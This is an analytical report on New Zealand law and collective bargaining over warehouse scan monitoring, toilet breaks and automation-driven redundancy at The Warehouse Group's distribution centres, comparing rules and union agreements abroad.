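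Workers also have a right to be involved before the company decides whether its facilities are adequate or makes a change that may affect their health or safety. The company must give them relevant information in time, let them contribute to the decision, take their views into account and tell them the outcome. A company that does not do this can be fined up to NZ$100,000. The duty covers agency workers as well as employees. It would apply to the drones and the robot, since Parker himself says the drones change the risks of the job.

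Parliament amended the 2015 Act in the middle of 2026, but Creagh (2026), in *New Zealand enacts significant health and safety reforms*, reports that most of the changes take effect only on 1 April 2027. Under the changes, businesses must concentrate on "critical" risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously harm someone. According to WorkSafe's *Understanding the changes to health and safety law*, a business with 20 or more workers must still manage its other risks too. The Warehouse Group is far above that size, so it will still have to provide toilets, though preventing falls from height will take priority.

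### Disability and pregnancy

Someone with a medical reason for frequent toilet visits has a stronger claim. Under the Employment Relations Act, an employee can bring a personal grievance, the standard legal claim against an employer, if the employer treats them worse directly or indirectly because of a disability or their sex, which includes pregnancy. The Human Rights Act 1993 also prohibits rules that look neutral but disadvantage these groups without good reason. Under that Act, employers are expected to accommodate a disability unless doing so would be unreasonable.

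Suppose a supervisor questions every worker who goes more than ten minutes without scanning an item. The rule applies to everyone, but a worker with Crohn's disease may have to explain themselves several times a week. Once the employer knew about the condition, it would need a good reason not to exempt that worker. The law comes close to giving such workers a right to use the toilet when they need to, but only if they tell their employer about the condition.

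### What the Privacy Act allows

A scan record linked to a worker's login is personal information, so the Privacy Act 2020 applies to it. The Act sets out numbered principles instead of detailed rules for each technology, and several apply when a supervisor uses a gap in the scans to ask where a worker has been.

Under principle 1, an employer may collect personal information only for a lawful purpose connected with its activities, and only if the collection is necessary for that purpose. Keeping accurate stock records is clearly a lawful purpose, and measuring the pace of work generally is too. The company would have more trouble justifying a report that lists every gap of two minutes, because hourly or daily totals would be enough to measure pace.

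Principle 3 requires the company to take reasonable steps to tell workers that it is collecting the information, why, who will receive it, and that they can see and correct it. A worker who first learns from a reprimand that supervisors can look up scan gaps probably has not been properly notified. Since 1 May 2026, principle 3A has also required organisations to notify people when collecting information about them from someone else. It could apply to a labour-hire agency that receives its workers' pick rates from a distribution centre.

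The means of collection must also be fair and not unreasonably intrusive (principle 4). A barcode reader is hard to challenge on this ground because the job requires it. But asking a worker to explain an absence also counts as collecting information under the Act, and the answer may be about their health. Asking a worker in front of colleagues what they were doing in the toilet for twelve minutes is much easier to call unfair than asking whether their scanner is working, and following them there would be even harder to defend.

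Before using the information, the employer must take reasonable steps to check that it is accurate, complete and not misleading (principle 8). A log that shows a twelve-minute gap but not the blocked aisle that caused it is incomplete, so a supervisor who relied on the log alone would find that hard to justify.

Under Principle 10, the company can generally use information it has collected only for the original purpose or a directly related one, unless the worker agrees or another exception applies. If the company told its staff what Parker told reporters about the purpose of the scanning, a supervisor who used the records to police toilet visits would be going beyond that purpose. The company could reply that any long gap in scanning affects efficiency, whatever the cause, and a tribunal might accept that more readily for a 40-minute absence than for an eight-minute one.

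The company also may not keep the records longer than it needs them (principle 9). The Act sets no number of days, so a New Zealand tribunal would have to decide whether a period like the 31 days in the French Amazon case is too long.

### How a worker can see the records and complain

Principle 6 gives everyone a right to ask for personal information an organisation holds about them. A worker does not need a lawyer, a form or a reason. The request could name a few dates and ask for the scan log, any list of gaps or scores, and any notes or messages where a supervisor discussed the worker's absences. The company must respond as soon as it reasonably can, and within 20 working days unless it has grounds for an extension. It can withhold some material, for example to protect another person's privacy, but it would seldom have grounds to withhold the worker's own scan times.

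A worker who gets no answer, or thinks the company has misused the records, can complain for free to the Privacy Commissioner, the independent official who oversees the Act. The Commissioner usually tries to settle complaints, but can also investigate them and order an organisation to hand over information it has wrongly withheld. A worker complaining of misuse generally has to show both a breach of a principle and some harm. Significant humiliation or loss of dignity counts as harm, so a public reprimand for using the toilet could be enough.

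If the complaint does not settle, it can go to the Human Rights Review Tribunal, which can award damages of up to NZ$350,000, though awards are usually far smaller. The Commissioner cannot impose a fine like the one Amazon received in France. A large company therefore risks less money under the Privacy Act than under European privacy law.

One worker's request would show only that worker's records. If 30 workers requested their records for the same fortnight and compared them, they might find out whether supervisors were asking about short gaps, and asking some people more than others. The union could help its members write the requests.

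### When the biometric code would apply

The Biometric Processing Privacy Code has applied to new systems since November 2025 and to existing systems since August 2026. It covers software that recognises or classifies people by physical features or characteristic behaviour, such as their face, fingerprints, voice or way of walking. An organisation must show that such a system is effective and that its benefits are in proportion to the privacy risk, and must put safeguards in place. The code also restricts the use of biometric information to infer things like health or mood.

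A barcode scan records what a logged-in worker did to a box. It does not measure the worker's body, so the code probably does not apply to scans alone, even if the worker is identifiable. It would probably apply if workers unlocked the scanner with a fingerprint, or if cameras used face recognition to follow them around the building. Whether it covers voice headsets is less clear, and may depend on whether the software confirms who is wearing the headset or only turns spoken numbers into text. Nobody has publicly alleged that The Warehouse Group uses any of these systems in its distribution centres.

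### Challenging a warning or dismissal

A worker who receives a warning over scan gaps can bring a personal grievance, claiming that the employer unjustifiably disadvantaged them. The Employment Relations Authority, the tribunal that first hears such claims, asks whether the employer did what a fair and reasonable employer could have done in the circumstances. It must consider whether the employer investigated properly, raised its concerns, gave the worker a chance to respond and genuinely considered the explanation.

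Under this test, an employer that intends to discipline someone over a long absence has to ask about it first, because a warning based only on the log would be unfair. Workers find being asked about toilet breaks humiliating, but the question may also protect them. The employer could avoid most of the embarrassment by asking in private, and only about absences long enough to matter.

Parliament made such claims harder to win with the *Employment Relations Amendment Act 2026* (New Zealand Legislation, 2026), which came into force on 21 February 2026. Previously, the Authority could overlook flaws in the employer's process only if they were minor and had not led to unfair treatment. Now it can overlook more serious flaws too, as long as they did not lead to unfair treatment. The Authority must also consider whether the worker obstructed the employer's inquiry, and an employer might try to use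 that against someone who was too embarrassed to answer. Workers now get no remedy if their own serious misconduct contributed to the situation, according to *Major Employment Law Changes Are Now in Force*, a summary by the law firm Sharp Tudhope. A toilet visit is not serious misconduct, but lying about a long absence could be.

An employee normally has 90 days to raise a grievance of this kind with the employer. If a supervisor reprimanded someone in March 2026, when Hayley Courtney began pursuing the toilet complaint, the deadline would have been about June.

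New Zealand courts have dealt with new ways of recording staff, but apparently not with scan gaps or timed toilet visits. In 2006 the Employment Court heard a dispute between the cleaning company OCS and a union over finger scanning to record working hours. Consultation was a central issue. Other cases concern breaks. Employment New Zealand's *Derbie v Tranzurban Hutt Valley Limited [2019] NZEmpC 37* (2019) summarises the claim of a bus driver who often lost scheduled rest breaks to traffic delays and road works. A warehouse worker who spends a break catching up on a target could make a similar argument. An appeal before the New Zealand Court of Appeal (2025) centred on whether a split shift can count as separate work periods, which affects how many breaks a worker gets but has little bearing on toilet visits.

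### Replacing people with machines

An employer in New Zealand does not have to be losing money to make someone redundant. In *G N Hale & Son Ltd v Wellington Caretakers* (1990), the Court of Appeal accepted that an employer may make its business more efficient even if the business would have survived without the change, and gave automation as an example. The decision remains a serious obstacle to stopping automation through the courts.

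Later courts have looked more closely at the employer's reasons. In *Grace Team Accounting Ltd v Brake* (2014), the Court of Appeal upheld a ruling against a firm that had made an employee redundant after getting its financial figures wrong. An employer therefore needs a genuine business reason that stands up to inspection, and must follow a fair process.

The process starts with the duty of good faith. If an employer proposes a decision that is likely to cost employees their jobs, it must give the people affected the relevant information and let them comment before it decides. Suppose the company wants to end five of twelve stock-counting jobs because of the drones:

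1. It tells the counters what it proposes and why, how it would choose the five, and which other jobs are vacant.
2. The counters and their union respond. They might suggest using fewer agency workers, or waiting until two people retire.
3. The company considers the suggestions with an open mind and then decides.
4. It looks for other work for anyone whose job is to end, and gives notice to those it cannot place.

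The company can keep some information confidential if it has a good reason, such as protecting its commercial position. That might cover the price it paid for the drones. It cannot withhold a whole document just because part of it is confidential, so it would have difficulty hiding a forecast of how many counters it would need.

The courts also expect an employer to seriously consider redeployment, even if the employment agreement does not mention it. In *Wang v Hamilton Multicultural Services Trust* (2010), the Employment Court ruled against an employer that had made a finance worker redundant when the worker could have moved into a new role with some extra training. Parker's promise to retrain and redeploy people "wherever we can" partly restates what a fair employer must already do. It does not guarantee anyone a job, and the company does not have to create a vacancy if no suitable one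 exists.

New Zealand employees have no general statutory right to redundancy pay, however long they have worked for an employer. A counter with 25 years' service whose employment agreement did not mention redundancy pay would be entitled to notice, wages and any holiday pay owed, but no redundancy pay.

The consultation duty is also weaker when a team shrinks without dismissals. If the company expects to lose five counters through retirement and transfers, it may conclude that no existing employee's job is at risk and that the specific duty to provide information does not apply. It would still have to act in good faith about a proposal that might affect its employees. But the law mainly protects current employees and does little to preserve the number of jobs, which is a large part of Courtney's worry.

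The duty to consult can also depend on what the company expected when it told investors about the new automation in October 2025. If it expected workers to lose their jobs, it should have consulted them before committing to the plan, but if it expected no dismissals, the specific duty probably did not arise.

Temporary and agency workers have less protection. A genuine fixed-term job can end on its agreed date without a redundancy. An agency worker is employed by the agency, but since 2020 a worker with a grievance against the agency has been able to apply to add the business that controlled their work to the case. This could help an agency worker if a supervisor at the distribution centre treated them unfairly, but it would not oblige The Warehouse Group to keep using the same number of agency workers.

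The Act requires every collective agreement to include a job protection clause for employees whose work passes to another business through contracting out or a sale. The clause sets out what their employer will negotiate with the new employer. It must therefore cover payroll staff whose work goes to Tata, but it need not cover a stock counter whose work goes to the company's own drone. This is probably because Parliament was worried about cleaners and caterers losing their jobs when a contract changed hands.

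### When workers may strike over these issues

A union can lawfully strike for a clause on automation or monitoring if the strike relates to bargaining for a collective agreement that will cover the strikers. Bargaining must have begun at least 40 days earlier, which means by early October for a strike on 12 November. Any previous agreement covering the strikers must have reached its expiry date, though its terms may still apply during bargaining. A majority of the members who vote must approve the strike in a secret ballot, and the union must give written notice.

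Workers may also strike without a ballot if they have reasonable grounds to believe the strike is justified by safety or health. A group of workers whose supervisors stopped them from using the toilet might qualify. But if the employer challenged a strike that did not meet the usual bargaining conditions, the workers would have to prove it was justified. A strike over one worker's personal grievance, or over the meaning of an existing agreement, is unlawful.

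Courtney's demand for contractual protection is consistent with bargaining, and none of the coverage mentions a legal challenge. The union's strike notice had to state where the strike would take place and when it would start and end, and a copy had to go to the head of the government department responsible for employment. The notice should show whether the strike was planned to last 24 hours.

These rules also apply if workers agree to pick below their normal rate, because the Act treats that as a strike. Since July 2025, employers have been able to deduct either a calculated amount or a flat 10 percent from workers' pay for this kind of partial strike. Workers who walk out for a whole day can lose all of that day's pay.

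In bargaining, neither side may mislead the other, and each must, on request, provide information reasonably necessary to support the claims it makes there. If the company claims during bargaining that the drones have eliminated no roles, the union can ask for the stock team's headcount before and after the drones were introduced. The company could likewise ask the union to support any claim it makes in bargaining about timed toilet visits.

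### Two laws aimed at the problem

California passed a law on warehouse quotas, AB 701, in 2021. It requires large warehouse employers to give workers a written description of any quota and of what may happen if they miss it. An employer may not enforce a quota that keeps workers from taking their breaks or using the toilet, including the time it takes to walk there. A worker who believes a quota has kept them from doing so can ask for the last 90 days of their own speed data. If the employer punishes a worker within 90 days of such a request or a complaint, the law presumes retaliation unless the employer can show otherwise.

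In 2024 California's labour commissioner fined Amazon US$5.9 million for failing to give workers written notice of quotas at two warehouses. Amazon disputed this and said it has no fixed quotas. The case shows a weakness in California's law, because an employer that ranks workers against each other, or leaves them to guess what pace is safe, can argue that it has no quota to disclose.

The New South Wales law that followed the Woolworths dispute is broader because it makes unreasonable tracking by any kind of software a health and safety matter. It also provides for union officials with a safety entry permit to inspect a digital system if they suspect a breach. Such an inspection could have resolved several open questions about The Warehouse Group's scanners, though employers worry about giving outsiders access to confidential software.

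New Zealand could copy the New South Wales approach fairly easily, because much of its 2015 Act follows the same Australian model law. The California approach would need new rules on quotas, but would make it clearer to workers what they can do.

### Whether New Zealand needs a similar rule

Workers can already get much of what these laws offer, but only by combining several statutes. A picker would have to know that toilet access comes from safety regulations, that scan records come under the Privacy Act, and that a reprimand may be grounds for a grievance with a 90-day limit. Few will work that out after an unpleasant conversation with a supervisor. Adding one sentence to the regulations would remove most of the doubt and also protect people with no union. It would state that workers may use the toilet when they need to and that employers may not penalise them for the time this reasonably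 takes.

Opponents of a special law can fairly argue that the existing duties are broad enough and that WorkSafe should enforce them instead. New Zealand also has far fewer giant warehouses than California, so such a law might cover only a few employers. A badly written rule could make monitoring worse. If employers had to subtract toilet time from each worker's score, they might start asking workers to record their toilet breaks. Building a general allowance into the target would avoid this, as would banning questions about short gaps in work.

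The case for a narrow rule on toilet access seems strong to me, because it would place almost no burden on a decent employer. A broad law on workplace software is harder to judge. The New South Wales law is too new for anyone to know whether it changes much, and a vague duty might add paperwork while doing little to protect workers.

Before the November 2026 election, the government's approach to AI, set out in its July 2025 strategy, was to rely on existing laws instead of a new AI statute. Its 2026 safety reforms aimed to focus businesses on the most serious dangers. Coverage of the dispute does not mention any party proposing a warehouse quota law.

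The 2026 safety reforms will, however, let unions, employer organisations and industry groups draft their own codes of practice from April 2027. They will submit these to WorkSafe, which will decide whether they meet the criteria for a minister's approval. A business that follows an approved code will count as having met its legal duty on the risk it covers. A code for distribution centres could set a minimum allowance for toilet visits and specify how long a worker can go between scans before a supervisor may ask why. Employers would not have to follow it, but many might prefer a clear standard to a dispute with an inspector.

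## What a collective agreement could add

A collective agreement could turn Richard Parker's promise to consult, retrain and redeploy staff into terms that union members can enforce. It could also add protections that New Zealand law does not provide, such as guaranteed redundancy pay and a clear limit on how supervisors use scan records. The hardest jobs to protect are those the company leaves unfilled when somebody retires, because most job security clauses apply only when an employer wants to remove a particular person.

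### What the company has agreed to before

The agreement for the distribution centres is not public, but an expired one for shop staff gives some idea of what the company has been willing to sign. The Warehouse's *Collective Employment Agreement 2017* (2017) ran from August 2017 to July 2019. It required the company to brief the union before discussing possible redundancy with any worker, and to give affected staff one month's notice. Redundancy pay was six weeks' wages after the first year of service, plus two weeks for each further year, capped at 20 weeks.

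Workers reached that maximum after eight years, so someone with 28 years' service received no more than someone with eight. If the distribution centres have the same scale, the long-serving workers Hayley Courtney described all reached the maximum years ago.

The company owed no redundancy pay if it offered a substantially similar position at the same site or one reasonably close. It had to give first consideration to people whose roles were ending, but could still choose a better-qualified applicant. If the company moved someone to a lower-paid position, it froze their hourly rate until the rate for the new position overtook it. Casual workers had no redundancy terms.

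The redundancy clause does not mention new technology and expressly rules out any guarantee of employment. A promise that machines will not readily replace people would therefore go well beyond what shop staff had. But the same agreement let a mediator make a final and binding decision in disputes over changes to working hours, so the company has previously agreed to let an outsider settle a dispute about how it organises work.

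### From notice to a veto

The table lists the main kinds of job protection, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Protection | What workers get | Cost to the employer | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Warning months before a machine arrives | Some loss of secrecy | Whatever the employer does next |
| Consultation | A chance to comment before the decision | Some delay | The employer can still go ahead |
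| Joint technology committee | Regular discussion of future plans | Paid meeting time | Usually no power to stop a purchase |
| Retraining | Paid training for different work | Wages and trainers | People who cannot do the new job, or have none to go to |
| Redeployment with pay protection | Another job at the old rate | Higher wages than the new job normally pays | The outsider who would have filled that vacancy |
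| Enhanced redundancy pay | More money on leaving | A lump sum per redundancy | People who retire or resign, and usually temporary staff |
| Ban on forced redundancies | A job until the ban expires | Wages for work it may not need | Unfilled vacancies, and everyone after the expiry date |
| Veto | Power to refuse a machine | The savings it would have made | Machines already in use, and sales lost to rivals |

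The company could easily have given workers notice in this case, because it told investors about new automation 13 months before the strike. Timing matters more for a committee, because once a company has signed a contract for a robot, workers can discuss rosters and training but probably not whether to buy it.

Employers sometimes resist even the weaker terms. Thousands of Australian road transport workers struck for 24 hours in September 2026, and the Transport Workers' Union's *Largest Ever Road Transport Strikes for a Fair Future* lists consultation and retraining on new technology among their demands.

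The cost of better redundancy pay is easier to estimate. Suppose a stock counter with 25 years' service earns NZ$1,200 a week. Under the shop workers' scale, which is capped at 20 weeks' wages, they would receive NZ$24,000. Without the cap, they would receive 54 weeks' wages, or NZ$64,800. Removing the cap would add 34 weeks' wages to the cost of the redundancy and give the company a reason to look harder for another job for that person.

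A union can also negotiate a payment for jobs lost to machines. Las Vegas hotel workers did this in 2023, winning US$2,000 for each year of service if technology eliminates their job. It is hard to prove why a job was lost when a company installs a robot and reorganises a department in the same year. A clause that covered every redundancy would avoid that argument, but cost more.

A ban on forced redundancies lasts only as long as both sides keep renewing it. Big W, an Australian discount chain owned by Woolworths, had such a ban. The Bendigo Advertiser's *Big W changes clause for big forced redundancies* reports that a new agreement left it out and that the chain announced shop closures soon afterwards. Josh Cullinan, a retail union secretary, said workers were never told about the deletion. Big W replied that the new agreement had strengthened redundancy entitlements.

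The exact wording of an agreement matters too. A dispute at a Coles distribution centre in Sydney went to the Fair Work Commission over how much notice the company owed workers it did not need to stay until the last day of operation. The commission found part of the agreement ambiguous but refused to rewrite it because it could not establish what the two sides had meant.

### Temporary workers and empty positions

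The Warehouse's union already has experience negotiating protections for agency workers. MSC NewsWire's *New wage deal at Countdown distribution sets bench mark for triangular employment* describes its agreements at the distribution centres of two supermarket groups, Countdown and Foodstuffs, which require agency workers to be made permanent employees, within six months in Foodstuffs' case. The union's North Island agreement with the logistics company Toll has a similar six-month rule, according to ITF's *New Zealand Toll workers secure new collective agreement*.

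Converting agency workers to permanent employees gives them the same protection as other permanent staff when the employer introduces machines. It also limits the employer's freedom to cut hours after Christmas, and an employer could avoid the rule by ending placements after five months.

To address unfilled vacancies, the agreement would need a clause that protects the number of positions rather than individual workers. The company could agree to keep a minimum number of permanent positions at each site, or to fill a set share of vacancies. A milder version would require it to report all hours worked every quarter, including agency hours, so that the union could at least see when a team was shrinking. A fixed minimum is expensive if sales fall, and few retailers would accept one without an escape clause.

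### What the American dockworkers won

Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts have an unusually strong clause on automation. The *Master Contract* between their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, and USMX, an alliance of port employers, runs from October 2024 to September 2030. It bars equipment that is "devoid of human interaction", according to Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*. Other new technology needs the union's agreement, and an arbitrator decides if the two sides cannot agree.

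Employers can still introduce partial automation, but must guarantee jobs alongside it. *Dockworkers walked off 36 ports on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts* (Rojas, 2026) describes a guarantee of one additional job for each semi-automated crane. A rule like this stops employers from leaving the guaranteed positions vacant when workers retire, but it could also preserve work that nobody needs.

The union had wanted more, having firmly rejected semi-automation as well, according to The Maritime Executive's *ILA Members Ratify 6 Year Contract with Accommodations for Technology*. The employers also made concessions. The union said the employers agreed to involve it much earlier, before buying software or equipment, according to the trade news site Supply Chain Dive.

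The 2025 ban on full automation uses wording similar to what the two sides agreed on in 2018, as FreightWaves reported at the time, so it has already survived one renewal. It will be up for negotiation again in 2030. Rojas reasonably calls it a delay rather than a settlement, since a crane that needs one person today may need none by then.

West coast dockworkers have very different terms. PMA, the port employers' association there, quotes a contract that forbids the union to interfere with labour-saving devices and recognises that robotic terminals displace workers. Strong unions in the same industry have therefore taken opposite positions on whether to resist automation.

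The Warehouse's workers have far less bargaining power than the US east coast dockworkers, whose three-day strike in October 2024 stopped container traffic at 36 ports. A strike at two distribution centres can leave a retailer's shelves half empty, but its customers can buy similar goods at Kmart.

### Clauses on monitoring

An employer usually gives up less by agreeing to limits on monitoring than by guaranteeing jobs, since it can keep its scanners and still measure the pace of work. A disclosure clause would require the company to list what the devices record, which reports supervisors can open and what triggers an alert. Preparing the list would take some staff time, and a few workers might use the information to avoid alerts. Disclosure alone would not stop a supervisor from questioning a worker about a toilet visit.

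A collective agreement could go further by limiting the use of monitoring in discipline. Delivery drivers in Palmdale, California, who worked for an Amazon contractor, won such a limit in 2023. According to PR Newswire's *Workers Approve Agreement Including Better Pay, Safety Protections*, the contractor could not discipline them based "solely" on Amazon's surveillance technology. "Solely" leaves a large loophole, because a manager can add a brief observation of their own and rely on both. The Woolworths clause on working speed leaves managers similar room for interpretation. The Palmdale clause also bound only the contractor. When the deal was announced, Common Dreams reported that the contractor might be losing its Amazon contract, and Amazon ended the relationship that summer.

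Human review requires a manager to check the record and hear the worker's explanation before imposing any penalty. It is valuable where software issues warnings automatically, but it would do much less at The Warehouse, where the union complains that supervisors follow workers and tell them off.

Excluding toilet time from performance measures would address the union's complaint most directly. The simplest method is to build a general allowance into the target and bar supervisors from asking about gaps shorter than, say, 15 minutes. The company would lose little work, because workers already take toilet breaks, but it would have more trouble catching somebody who takes several long breaks a day. A supervisor could still follow a worker down an aisle, so the clause would have to cover questions and reprimands from any source, whether or not a scanner is involved.

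The agreement could also change how the company measures breaks. The shop workers' agreement gave them 15-minute breaks, longer than the legal minimum, but counted the time from when they left their work station until they returned. In a distribution centre, a worker might spend a third of that time walking. Counting from when workers reach the break room would cost the company a few minutes' pay per person per shift.

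Workers can already request their own scan records, so a data clause would mainly help them as a group. The company could regularly give the union figures, without names, on how often supervisors queried short gaps and how many warnings followed. These figures would show patterns that no worker can see alone, though in a small team people might guess who a figure referred to.

If Parker is right that the company does not track bathroom use, it could put that statement in the agreement and give up almost nothing. It might still refuse, because signing such a clause during a public dispute could look like an admission. The Markup's *Fearing AI Will Take Their Jobs, Workers Plan a Long Battle* reports a comparable assurance from an Amazon spokesman, who said employees can take short breaks at any time to use the toilet. Workers can rely much less on an assurance to a reporter than on a clause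 in an agreement.

### The Council of Trade Unions' model clauses

New Zealand's main union federation offered its affiliates a set of ready-made clauses in April 2025. The New Zealand Council of Trade Unions' *Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* (2025) recommends that employers agree to:

- give advance notice of any AI tool they are considering, and assess its effects together with workers and the union;
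- introduce the tool only if the union agrees after the assessment;
- cause no job losses or significant changes to work through AI without the union's prior agreement;
- use AI only for its original purpose, and never introduce it to support disciplinary action;
- install monitoring technology only for defined health and safety purposes, and only with the union's agreement;
- let workers see, correct and in some cases delete data about themselves;
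- keep people responsible for important decisions, and explain those decisions to the workers they affect.

Other clauses cover training, job quality, bias and a fair share of the gains. The clauses on introducing AI and on job losses amount to a veto, which goes considerably further than Courtney, who accepts the robot and wants redeployment. No published New Zealand agreement appears to have adopted the model clauses, and according to the guide, unions are expected to adapt them.

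The union would have to reword these clauses for The Warehouse. The guide describes AI as technology that performs tasks requiring human-level intelligence, which would hardly cover a barcode reader, so the company could sign most of the clauses and keep using scan records as before. The surveillance clause covers more than AI, but it deals with equipment an employer installs, and the scanners are already there. It is also so strict that it would forbid new equipment for measuring pick rates. A clause about "any software that records, times or rates work" would fit this dispute better than one about AI.

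### Amazon's first North American contract

On 13 November 2026, the day after the strike in New Zealand, an arbitrator imposed a three-year contract on Amazon and the Canadian union Unifor, covering about 800 workers at a warehouse in Delta, British Columbia. Monitoring had been the hardest issue in the talks. *Amazon 'significantly impaired' attempts to seal union deal, mediator finds* (Sagan, 2026) reports that Amazon wanted to be able to change its rules on productivity and "inactive time" without challenge from the union. The mediator accepted that a company would want consistent rules across its warehouses, but found that this demand went beyond what was normal.

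Progressive International's *Amazon Workers Have Won a First North American Contract* (2026), a sympathetic account, reports that the union kept its right to challenge the pace of work and can take disputes to binding arbitration. Amazon may therefore have to defend a target before an outside arbitrator, although these terms don't abolish any targets. Unifor's *Amazon workers in Delta win first union contract in North America* (2026) lists severance pay of up to 18 weeks, slightly less than The Warehouse offered its shop staff in 2017.

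King, who saw the award, reports in *Amazon Workers In B.C. Have Made Labour History* (2026) that it improves some conditions and leaves others unchanged. Amazon has gone to court to stop the contract, objecting that workers never voted on it and that some of them are trying to remove the union (ABC News, *Amazon vows to fight the company's first North American union contract*, 2026). The contract was three weeks old in early December, so it is too soon to know whether it has changed the pace of work.

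### The employers' objections and the unions' reply

Employers object first to losing flexibility. A retailer that needs a union's or an arbitrator's approval for each machine could miss a Christmas season while it waits. USMX argued in *How Port Modernization Is Critical to Supporting the Future* (2024) that most American ports had little new land and needed technology to move more cargo through their existing sites.

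They also worry about competing with rivals that are not bound by the same terms. This is a reasonable worry for The Warehouse Group, because Kmart and Briscoe are automating and its own profits are thin. If the company alone pays to keep people it does not need, it may lose sales and eventually more jobs. The east coast port employers avoid much of this problem by sharing one contract. New Zealand unions have been less likely to get an industry-wide deal since December 2023, when Parliament repealed a law that let them bargain for minimum terms across an industry.

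Parker objects that nobody can guarantee what roles will look like in the future. He is right about roles, but the company could promise workers continued employment at the same pay without promising that anyone will still count stock by hand. A New Zealand collective agreement lasts at most three years, so the company would not have to predict its needs beyond that. Matt Toner of Australia's United Workers Union argues in the union's *Academic report details experiences of warehouse workers retrenched due to automation* that even automated warehouses need people, and that companies should keep their experienced staff on the same conditions.

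A three-year ban on forced redundancies might also cost the company less than it fears. Leaving half of all vacancies unfilled could shrink a workforce by about a sixth over those three years without any dismissals. The company would still make much of its saving, and its long-serving workers would keep their jobs. But the site would offer far fewer permanent jobs to new workers, unless the union also won a clause on vacancies.
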